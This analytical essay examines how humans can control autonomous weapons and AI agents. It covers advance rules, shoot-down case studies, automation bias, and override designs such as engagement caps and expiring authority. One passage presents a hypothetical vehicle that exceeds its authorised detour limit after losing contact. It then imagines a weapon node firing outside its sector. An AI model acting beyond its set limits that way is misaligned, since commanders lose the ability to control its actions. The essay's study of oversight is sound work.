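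Circumstances may also change while the rule is running. If the two sides agree on a truce at 15:00, the node will keep firing until 16:00 unless somebody switches it off. If the frigate moves 20 kilometres, its sector may now cover a civilian air route. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, proposes a checklist for planners that covers flight paths, engagement areas, how long a weapon may run without human contact, and which targets it may attack in each phase of an operation. Deveraux prefers this to sweeping bans because planners can fit the limits to the mission. The checklist would make staffs think about changing conditions, though they can plan only for changes they think of.

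Judgements about civilian harm are the hardest to write down. Deveraux quotes Leonard Kahn, who argues that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant, and Robert Sparrow, who argues that telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones depends on context, often political context. Deveraux replies that a machine could look for the usual signs of a fighter, such as a weapon, an enemy uniform and presence in an enemy-held area. That seems optimistic for a war among villages, where farmers may carry rifles. This problem matters less for a ship's defences against missiles, which can't surrender, and Sparrow concedes that in some roles the question of surrender seldom or never comes up.

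But even a lawful shot at a drone can kill bystanders, for example if the wreckage falls on a ferry. A rule could sensibly forbid firing when a vessel lies under the drone's path, but it would also forbid firing when the drone is about to hit a warship with 200 sailors aboard and the vessel underneath is a fishing boat with a crew of two. Someone could write an exception for that case, and then an exception to the exception for a drone that looks like a decoy. Whether the captain would think a shot reasonable depends on how many people are at risk, how likely the drone is to hit and how many other defences remain, and the captain won't know most of this at 13:40.

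A commander can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing the area carefully. Deveraux describes a paper that the United States gave to a UN meeting in 2018, which suggested confining an autonomous weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex. Using the weapon there would resemble firing artillery at the same ground. People can judge days ahead that the area is a military objective, and the judgement holds as long as the area's contents stay the same. The approach doesn't suit a busy strait, which isn't itself a military objective.

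### Fixed rules, learned classifiers and interpreted intent

A great advantage of fixed rules is that people can read them. Anyone can look at the frigate's speed limits and predict which tracks will pass. But this advantage has limits, because the code that applies a rule can change while the rule on the screen stays the same, as happened with the update.

A *learned classifier* replaces the list of conditions with software trained on examples, which gives each object a label and a confidence score. A good one might have recognised the helicopter from the radar echo of its rotor, without any transponder. But nobody can tell from reading the software which objects it will label hostile. It has to be tested, and the tests cover only the conditions that the testers try. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, gives the example of a sensor that reports 95 percent confidence that an object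 is an enemy truck. That figure may be sound in good light and with scenes like those in the training data, but an enemy could produce the same figure with cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A commander who writes "engage above 95 percent" therefore sets a threshold for the software's score, which may differ greatly from the probability that the software is right.

An *AI agent*, which combines a large language model with tools and a memory, goes further by taking a goal in plain language and working out its own steps. CSIS reports that no one has yet fielded a weapon that can do everything from receiving a goal to choosing how to strike. But the Pentagon wants software of this kind, and in January 2026 it announced a $100 million prize for programs that turn plain-language orders into tasks for groups of autonomous vehicles.

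Two papers use the phrase "meaningful human command" for different ways of directing such machines. Devitt, who introduced it, proposes an *advance control directive*, modelled on the documents in which patients record which treatments they refuse, in case they later can't speak for themselves. The directive would describe the machine, the conditions it can work in, the missions and limits the commander authorises, the commander's attitude to risk and who is responsible for each function. Before signing it, the commander would rehearse in a simulation that slows fast events enough to follow.

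*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) starts from *mission command*, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. In its invented example, a driverless vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment ahead of speed and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. The vehicle repeats the mission and its limits back to the commander, as a human subordinate would. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once the news arrives. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the vehicle served the purpose of the order.

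That view is reasonable for an ambulance, since the soldier might have died waiting, but much less so for a weapon. Suppose the frigate's node lost contact with the captain and concluded that protecting the ship justified firing 3 kilometres outside its sector. The sector would then have limited the node only while the captain could enforce it. But as Deveraux reads the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a system that can't complete its mission within its limits must get new guidance from an operator, and if it can't reach one, it must self-destruct or return to base.

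*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) objects to agents of this kind on broader grounds. Older systems consult a person at thresholds that people set beforehand, whereas an agent built on a language model determines when to ask. For example, it might remember that the shade of a tree changed a vehicle's colour last time, and so accept a lower confidence this time. The model has to interpret even an explicit instruction to consult a person.

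Davidovic focuses mainly on agents that sift the data before a strike, and argues that a person's final approval does not fix the problem. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out a solid alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake. On this view, human judgement counts only if it helps to explain why a particular target was struck.

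Both 2026 papers expect agents to break a commander's intent into smaller goals and revise them as conditions change. Hepworth and colleagues see this as delegation, while Davidovic thinks it takes the judgement away from people. Delegation to a human officer works partly because the commander and officer share training and can question each other. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't carry over to machines and would rely on certification and repeated reports instead. Madison and colleagues describe how army commanders already ask subordinates to explain their plans in a *back-brief*, which lets a commander correct misunderstandings before the mission starts. But language models are very good at restating instructions, so a fluent back-brief from one is weak evidence of what it will do later.

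Davidovic's suggestion to keep the language model out of some parts of the control software could narrow the disagreement. The sector, time limit, ammunition and protected list could be fixed rules that the agent cannot reinterpret, though it could still choose sensors or routes. This would give up some of the flexibility that Hepworth and colleagues want, but only where a mistake would be most dangerous.

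### Is deciding in advance real command?

Commanders have always ordered acts they would not see. An officer who lays a minefield or plans artillery fire for later that night approves in advance its effects on whoever is there. Horowitz points out that even Phalanx in automatic mode involves two human judgements, one by the command that authorises its use and one by the operator who turns the mode on. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, set out seven principles for such weapons in a CNAS paper (2021). In a passage that Deveraux quotes, he holds that commanders have used appropriate human judgement if the weapon's actions are tied to "a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack".

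Decisions made in advance can be better than decisions made on the spot. The captain at 13:40 can consult a lawyer and look at a chart, which nobody can do in half a second. Devitt similarly argues that training can speed up instinctive responses but not careful reasoning.

Deveraux goes further and says that humans are always in control of autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them missions and decide where and when to use them. This standard for control is too broad, because it also covers the frigate, where people did all those things but nobody ever considered whether to fire at the helicopter.

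The objection to pre-authorisation is that an officer who approves a rule approves every shot it will allow without seeing the targets, whereas an officer who approves a single shot can see the object on the screen and may notice something that no rule mentions. Devitt acknowledges that medicine offers a discouraging precedent. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but a large body of research has failed to link them to the outcomes that matter, partly because conditions near the end of life change so fast. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited to functions that people are able to plan for, and won't change its mind. This only partly answers the objection, because much of the trouble in hospitals comes from changes in the patient's condition, and battles change quickly too.

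Devitt also holds that commanders can't truly consent to a directive if others have kept relevant facts from them. The frigate's captain approved a rule that relied on a working transponder check, which the ship no longer had.

The objection is stronger when the approved objects are more varied. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use autonomous weapons without reducing human accountability, which is why an autonomous tank would be a hard case. The rockets that Trophy intercepts are so alike that approving the rule is almost the same as approving each interception. Low, slow aircraft in a busy strait have much less in common. Before approving a rule, a captain can learn more about them by running the rule on recordings of real traffic. If the crew had replayed one earlier medical flight after the update, they would have seen the node mark it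 as hostile.

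## How well do people supervise weapons that act faster than they do?

When a captain switches a node to automatic, an operator normally stays at a console to watch it. Most public evidence of how well these operators supervise comes from official inquiries into aircraft that air defences shot down by mistake. Because investigators study failures, their reports can't show how often a supervisor stops a mistaken shot. But the reports do let readers compare what the machine recorded with how people responded.

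### Vincennes: accurate data and a wrong decision

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, which the Navy had hardly used in battle before. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The captain released the missiles by turning a firing key, so there was a human in the loop. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

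| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude that Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | Labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor read a military code and announced a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
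| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet | The captain held fire while radio warnings went unanswered |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude reached the captain soon afterwards, and the captain decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet | Launched two missiles |

The airliner had climbed steadily inside its assigned airway since take-off and had sent the same civil transponder code throughout. Aegis recorded this correctly, but the crew got both the code and the altitude wrong.

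The wrong code came from a device that picked up identification friend or foe (IFF) replies only from a set distance, which its operator had to change by hand. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off, then did not adjust the setting for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew on, the device stayed set to the distance of Bandar Abbas, where it probably picked up a reply from a parked military aircraft. Signals travelled unusually far in that day's weather. Aegis itself never attached the military code to the airliner's track.

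Nobody has fully explained the altitude error. One officer's console showed the aircraft climbing, but the tactical information coordinator, a sailor at another console, kept calling out that it was descending. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is already sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit. The investigators also thought the sailor might have read out the range, which was falling, and that listeners mistook it for altitude. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude at a glance, but trusted the sailor's reports. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that couldn't display altitude.

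Several of the crew later remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet, but according to the tapes it passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The Pentagon's first public statement repeated the mistake. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal corridor.

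The crew's expectations probably explain much of the mistake. An Iraqi attack had badly damaged another American ship, the *Stark*, the previous year, and the Navy had since reminded its captains that they need not wait to be fired on. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. In the month before the shoot-down, US ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. Although more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week, a crew challenging an aircraft had good reason to expect a military one.

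One officer on the *Vincennes* called out "possible" commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. On the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, the captain judged the same aircraft harmless, and two of the crew had taken it for a pilgrim flight. The comparison is imperfect, because the *Sides* wasn't in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't heading straight for it, but the frigate's crew reached the right answer in the same few minutes.

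Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the captain had acted prudently on the information available and that Aegis had worked as designed. He added that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information. His superiors disagreed about how much the last report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still unidentified, silent and closing at five or six miles a minute.

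Crist has the better case, since Fogarty counted altitude among the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. But if Crowe is right, neither better supervision of the data nor full automation would have changed the outcome. A node with a rule to fire on any unidentified aircraft that keeps approaching and ignores warnings would have shot down Flight 655 even with the correct altitude.

### Patriot: a crew that trusted the label

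During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft. On 22 March, a US battery's computer made the first mistake when it classified a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. The crew therefore took the symbol on their screen to mean that they were under attack. They checked for an IFF reply, got none, and fired, killing both airmen.

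The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the aircraft's classification as an anti-radiation missile to criteria that covered such missiles from all over the world, when the battery needed to recognise only those that Iraq might have. The descending Tornado met those criteria. Its encrypted IFF had failed, probably because it lost power without the cockpit instruments showing it. The battery could have checked for a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had never loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from America, and it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

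The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the false label and the aircraft's destruction. The RAF board that investigated thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising threats but had done little to practise recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

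It is less clear whether the crew started this engagement or only failed to stop it. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, describes Patriot's operating protocol in that war as "largely automatic". Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, blames the Army's decision to rely on automatic mode, in which the battery fires unless an operator halts it. In either case, the crew had time to question the label, but they had been taught not to.

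Commanders then tried to add a second check by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. At battalion headquarters, the officer in charge of the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired, and the missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

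Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. In it, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and each report made the others "increasingly confident". The centre then ordered two missiles launched. In both versions the track was false, but they differ on whether anyone meant to shoot. Either way, the corroboration is disturbing, because sensors can catch each other's mistakes only if they fail for different reasons. These batteries were of the same type, yet people treated their agreement as independent confirmation.

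An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board's judgement was possible only in hindsight. Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

Patriot otherwise did well in that war. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, and Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Patriot made only eleven engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft.

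The same arithmetic explains why operators struggle to know how much to trust the computer. Suppose it mislabels only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights, that produces about four false missiles alongside nine real ones, so 31 percent of the "missile" labels are wrong. An operator who has heard that the computer is 99.99 percent reliable with friendly aircraft would hardly guess that nearly a third of its alarms are false. In a heavy missile attack with few aircraft nearby, the operator would be right to trust nearly all of the same computer's alarms.

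### Gettysburg: a watch that didn't know its equipment had failed

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles in the Red Sea at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. One jet was lost after its crew ejected. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Here too the ship had the Aegis combat system, and Navy investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision.

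The strike group had launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen at about five that afternoon. By six the data link that lets ships and jets share their positions had failed, and it stayed down until after nine. The Houthis hit back with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected, so some of the strike aircraft switched to air defense, which surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

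The jets' IFF would have identified them if the ship's equipment had been working, but it had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch changed while the jets were on their way back, and that the new operators didn't know about the fault. They had no reason to doubt that an aircraft that didn't reply wasn't friendly. The invented frigate's node made the same inference from a check that no longer worked, but in that case software failed to detect the fault.

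The events after the first launch matter most for the idea of a human veto. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." A military lawyer on the strike group's staff saw that the supposed missile had become a friendly track. Yet for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off. The cruiser launched the second missile within about a minute of the first, and it also singled out a third jet as a target but did not fire on it. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators thought the strike group's admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. People had the authority to stop the firing and some of them had the information, but they did not combine the two in time.

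The equipment was partly to blame. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes Navy officers who said the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the service had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Investigators still found the captain's decision wrong given the information available, and faulted the captain for not understanding and reducing the weaknesses in equipment and training beforehand. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group it was meant to defend.

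The Navy relieved the captain of the *Gettysburg* in January 2025. The inquiry into the *Vincennes* did not blame its captain, who had also relied on a mistaken team. The Navy seems to have judged the *Gettysburg*'s captain partly on what a commander should know before a fight begins. That standard would also apply to many of the people who set up a node and then leave it to fire.

### Why supervisors miss the mistake

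Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, best explains the Tornado case. Calling it a personal failing would be harsh, since the Army had taught its crews to behave that way. It doesn't explain the *Vincennes* case, where the crew believed one another over an accurate machine. Guarding against both errors requires teaching operators to check any confident report, whether from a colleague or a computer.

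How readily people defer also depends on what they know about the technology. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice attributed to either a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance on the advice also varied with the difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves, and whether they had been told that the adviser was highly competent.

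The participants were members of the public with no ship at risk, so the effect may differ in size for a trained watch. But the shape of the curve is a problem for armed forces, because a short familiarisation course could move recruits from mild suspicion to excessive trust.

Loss of vigilance is an older finding. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. Patriot crews had a far duller task. About sixty batteries spent thirty days waiting for nine missiles, or roughly one missile for every 200 days of a battery's time. Hawley was not surprised when, in 2004, the general in charge of Army air defence asked his laboratory how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of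 panic".

The crews of the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* had too much to do, so boredom can't explain what happened. They lost situation awareness, a working knowledge of what is nearby and what it is likely to do next. Even automation that works can weaken this awareness. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research across several professions, links the loss to jobs that leave people passively watching and clicking. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) described a similar problem among Patriot officers. After twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air "have atrophied".

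A supervisor must also know what the machine will do next, and can easily lose track. The order to bring the launchers to ready, for example, would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. Operators who rarely intervene get little practice at predicting the machine, and they need that skill most on the few occasions when intervention matters.

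The Army had some warning of these problems. When it fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for operators to handle each step. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot's apparent success made the Army complacent. Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers in 1992, but by Hawley's account it had no effect.

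### Overloaded people will improvise

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, think the problem will get worse and that keeping a human in the loop won't solve it. Their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, probably from 2024, takes its title from a television comedy in which two women wrap sweets on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the sweets they can't wrap, and a satisfied supervisor orders the belt to go faster.

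Hill and Gerras argue that a person and a machine together can do worse than either alone if the machine sets the pace, contrary to the belief that their different strengths must make the combination better. More sensors and drones mean more decisions to make, and a person who can't slow the flow becomes a bottleneck. Asking for help fails if everyone is equally busy, and soldiers don't like to give up, so they improvise.

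People can keep up with a faster machine by approving many of its recommendations at once. An officer who clears a ship to fire on twenty missiles does this, which leaves a human in the loop in name while the machine makes the individual choices. People can also defer to the machine. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, software that reportedly recommended bombing targets in Gaza. The officer spent 20 seconds on each target and described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

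An overloaded operator may also change the machine's settings without permission. To clear the queue, the operator might lower the priority of some decisions, ask for shorter summaries, or let the software handle more cases alone. Each change may look sensible to the operator, but other parts of the network depend on those settings, and Hill and Gerras expect small adjustments to combine into failures that nobody planned for.

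The Patriot launchers are a real example of a changed setting producing an unforeseen result, although here commanders ordered the change and wanted more caution. The case suggests that even authorised changes are risky when the people giving orders afterwards don't have the new arrangement firmly in mind.

Lavender supports the essay's description of deference but not its explanation. No incoming missile forced officers to approve targets in 20 seconds. Another officer spoke of 36,000 targets waiting. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through that list in 200 hours. Ten officers who gave each target ten minutes would need 600 hours apiece, or 75 eight-hour shifts. A commander might find that intolerably slow, but hurrying would be a choice, which it is not aboard a ship under attack.

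Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons that kill without human intervention are probably inevitable, and that an AI system built to weigh the risk to people might choose more compassionately than a person using a decision aid. They mention research in which people judged job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had selected them. This is a worrying hint that recommendation software may lead the person approving a strike to see the targets as less human, but it offers little evidence about whether the software would be more compassionate by itself.

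The shoot-downs don't support removing people as clearly as the essay implies. If nobody had been at the console of the battery that shot down the Tornado, a fully automatic system would have acted on the same false label. A person there had a minute to doubt it. The *Vincennes* is better evidence for Hill and Gerras, since the crew made errors that the machine hadn't. But Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so removing the crew would not have settled what the aircraft was.

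Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends human judgement despite having misjudged a target. In 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised the shot, which wounded two Rangers. Ramos accepts that software might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, where someone at a window may be hanging out washing or taking aim.

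Ramos is more willing to consider autonomous weapons in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or high altitude. That seems reasonable for a missile in mid-ocean, but neither cruiser was operating in such a place. Air routes covered at least half the navigable Persian Gulf in 1988, and the *Gettysburg* fired into airspace where aircraft were returning to its own carrier.

### Ways to make supervision work better

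The most obvious reply to Hill and Gerras is to reduce the workload. On the *Vincennes*, the officer advising the captain about aircraft also had to relay reports about the air and surface fights by radio. Fogarty recommended taking the radio job away from that officer. Crowe wanted the ship's displays to separate crucial facts from the rest, and both suggested showing altitude on the large screen.

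More information doesn't always help. Ahmed and colleagues describe studies in which detailed explanations of an AI system's advice overloaded readers, who then accepted the advice more readily. Frequent warnings can also teach people to ignore them. A display showing "IFF not working" in large letters would probably have helped the *Gettysburg*'s new watch more than extra detail about every track.

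The Defense Science Board wanted to give Patriot's operators more control, which would also mean more work for them. That was sensible in Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Under a massed attack, the defenders could lose a round of shots because of the extra step. Supervision has to change with the air traffic, so somebody has to notice when the traffic changes.

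Crews can also practise disagreeing. The US Navy calls speaking up when a colleague is wrong "forceful backup", and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists its absence aboard the *Gettysburg* among the causes. The officer on the *Vincennes* who said "possible" commercial aircraft did speak up, but only once, and the others did not pursue it. Fogarty suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises fly airliners' routes and use airliners' transponder codes. Shooting one down in training would give a crew some reason to question an identification further the next time.

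Such exercises would also need to include false labels from the machine, often enough for operators to expect them. If a simulator contains only real threats, the crew that fires fastest gets the best score. The RAF board criticised Patriot training for something close to this. But practising disagreement helps only if the real engagement leaves time for it, and a crew with five seconds left has little time for discussion.

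The remaining reply is to move the human decision earlier, while people still have time to think. Several of the inquiries' recommendations do this, though they were not described as automation policy. The RAF board wanted the Patriot's criteria fitted to Iraq's missiles before the war began. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft. Fogarty wanted US ships to presume that aircraft above 25,000 feet were harmless, and wanted airliners to climb above that height before crossing the Gulf, rather than cross at altitudes like the 14,000 feet assigned to Flight 655.

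Any of these measures would have helped more than asking the person at the console for better judgment, but they depend on the equipment and traffic being as the planners expected. A strike group could decide in advance that no ship with a faulty IFF may fire on an unknown track near the carrier, but on the *Gettysburg* somebody would still have had to tell the new watch that the IFF was faulty.

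## What kind of override works when no one can react in time?

Even a careful decision made in advance can turn out wrong, and then somebody or something has to stop the node. An *override* is any means by which people stop, limit or withdraw a node's authority, including means that operate automatically. Having a manual override doesn't ensure that people will use it in time. The *Gettysburg*'s strike group could have ordered a cease-fire at any moment, but almost five minutes passed without one.

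| Override | When it acts | Time it needs | Communications it needs | What it has to sense correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aborting one shot | Between launch and impact | Enough for a person to judge and the order to arrive | A link to the weapon in flight | That this target is wrong |
| Switching mode, from automatic to approval | Between engagements | Seconds or more | A link to the node | That the node is making mistakes |
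| Cutting the node off from its launchers | Between engagements | Seconds or more | A switch on board, or a link | That the node is making mistakes |
| Authority that expires unless renewed | At the end of each period | None when it expires | Regular contact | The time |
| Caps on area, time and engagements | At the limit | None | None | Position, time or a count |
| Self-deactivation | When the node detects a fault or loses contact | None for a person | None | The node's own condition |
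| Independent monitor with a simpler backup | Before each action | A fraction of a second of computing | None | The situation, preferably through separate sensors |

Aborting a shot, switching mode and cutting the node off all require someone to suspect a mistake first. None of them would have saved the medical helicopter that the hypothetical frigate shot down, because nobody had time to stop the launch or any way to recall the interceptor. A mode switch would have protected only the next aircraft. Cutting the node off is more dependable than switching its mode, because a switch that physically disables the launchers works even if the software doesn't respond to commands. But on a network such as IBCS, disconnecting one computer may leave other launchers acting on the same faulty air picture.

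### How much harm comes before the stop?

The damage from a late stop follows from a simple multiplication:

wrong engagements before a stop = firing rate × share wrong × time to stop

If a node starts two engagements a second and half of them are wrong, it will start 10 wrong engagements in the 10 seconds people take to stop it. In that time, they have to notice the problem, decide what to do and get the order through. A crew that trains to respond in half the time also halves the number of wrong engagements, but a new node that fires twice as fast cancels the improvement.

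Suppose half of the node's engagements are wrong on average, and it may start only four before a person renews its authority. It would then average two wrong engagements per renewal, however fast it fires. At 20 engagements a second, it would reach this limit in 0.2 seconds, before most people could react. Without the limit, it would average 100 wrong engagements in 10 seconds.

Two wrong engagements is only an average. If the fault makes the node treat every civil aircraft as hostile, all four engagements may be wrong. The cap guarantees no more than four, which is more useful to know than the average because nobody knows beforehand what share of engagements will be wrong.

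But the cap may leave the ship undefended. Suppose eight supersonic missiles come over the horizon together while the fault is still wasting half the node's shots. The node uses up its four engagements in two seconds, and only two of them are against missiles. If an officer takes five seconds to renew the authority, the other six missiles cover 5 of the 28 kilometres to the ship in that time. A cap of sixteen would have let the node engage all eight, at the risk of up to sixteen mistakes. The captain could instead set different caps for different kinds of track. Almost no civilian aircraft fly faster than 200 metres per second below 300 metres, so the cap could be high for fast tracks at low altitude and as small as one for slow tracks.

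When an officer renews by reflex, the cap still reduces wrong engagements by slowing the node, but the officer is not supervising it. With five seconds between renewals, the node would start 36 engagements in a minute, 18 of them wrong, compared with 60 wrong ones without a cap.

Caps also add up across a fleet. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), as quoted by Gizmodo, describes a worst case in which a weapon keeps engaging the wrong targets until its magazine is empty, while others of the same type fail in the same way at the same time. Ten ships with the same faulty software and a cap of four each could make forty mistakes. To limit the whole fleet to twelve, the ships must stay in contact and keep a common count, or the commander must divide the twelve among them beforehand, in which case the ship under attack may have only one.

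### The flash crash and the five-second pause

Financial markets provide a well-documented case of an automatic halt that worked faster than people could. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes in the flash crash. A fund manager was using a program to sell E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and then began selling too. Their trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves because too few others wanted to buy them.

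The end of the fall was too fast for anyone to watch. As chief executive of CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, Donohue (2010) gives the timings in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue*. At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, with the last 6 points lost in 5 milliseconds. Many of the final sales were *stop orders*, standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, so each sale set off the next.

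CME's computers had a safeguard called Stop Logic, which paused trading for five seconds when stop orders were about to push the price further than a set distance (6 points for the E-mini). During the pause, the computers accepted new orders and cancellations but completed no trades. When trading resumed that afternoon, the price was slightly higher, and within three minutes it had risen more than 40 points.

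The pause broke the chain of sales and let buyers come in, but it did not repair or switch off anything. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. Few people could have weighed up the situation in five seconds, so many of the buyers were probably programs as well.

Individual shares had no equivalent safeguard, and some kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several of them, but the orders seem to have moved to exchanges that had not. More than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover, shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. The *circuit breakers* for the whole stock market, which halt all trading after a large fall, never tripped. Their thresholds were 10, 20 and 30 percent, and the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10. At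 that time of day, a fall of less than 20 percent would not have caused a halt anyway.

Donohue had an obvious interest in praising CME's safeguard. But according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, though the committee warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event.

In June 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a trial rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes on every exchange if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Price bands that move with the market later replaced it. Separate thresholds now halt trading across the whole market when it falls 7, 13 or 20 percent. The 7 percent threshold stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020.

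### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Two years after the flash crash, the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because nothing stopped its computers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight had installed new software on its order router, the system that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new software happened to activate it. The old program had once counted completed trades to determine when to stop, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting. On 1 August 2012 the server received 212 small orders and filled them over and over. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

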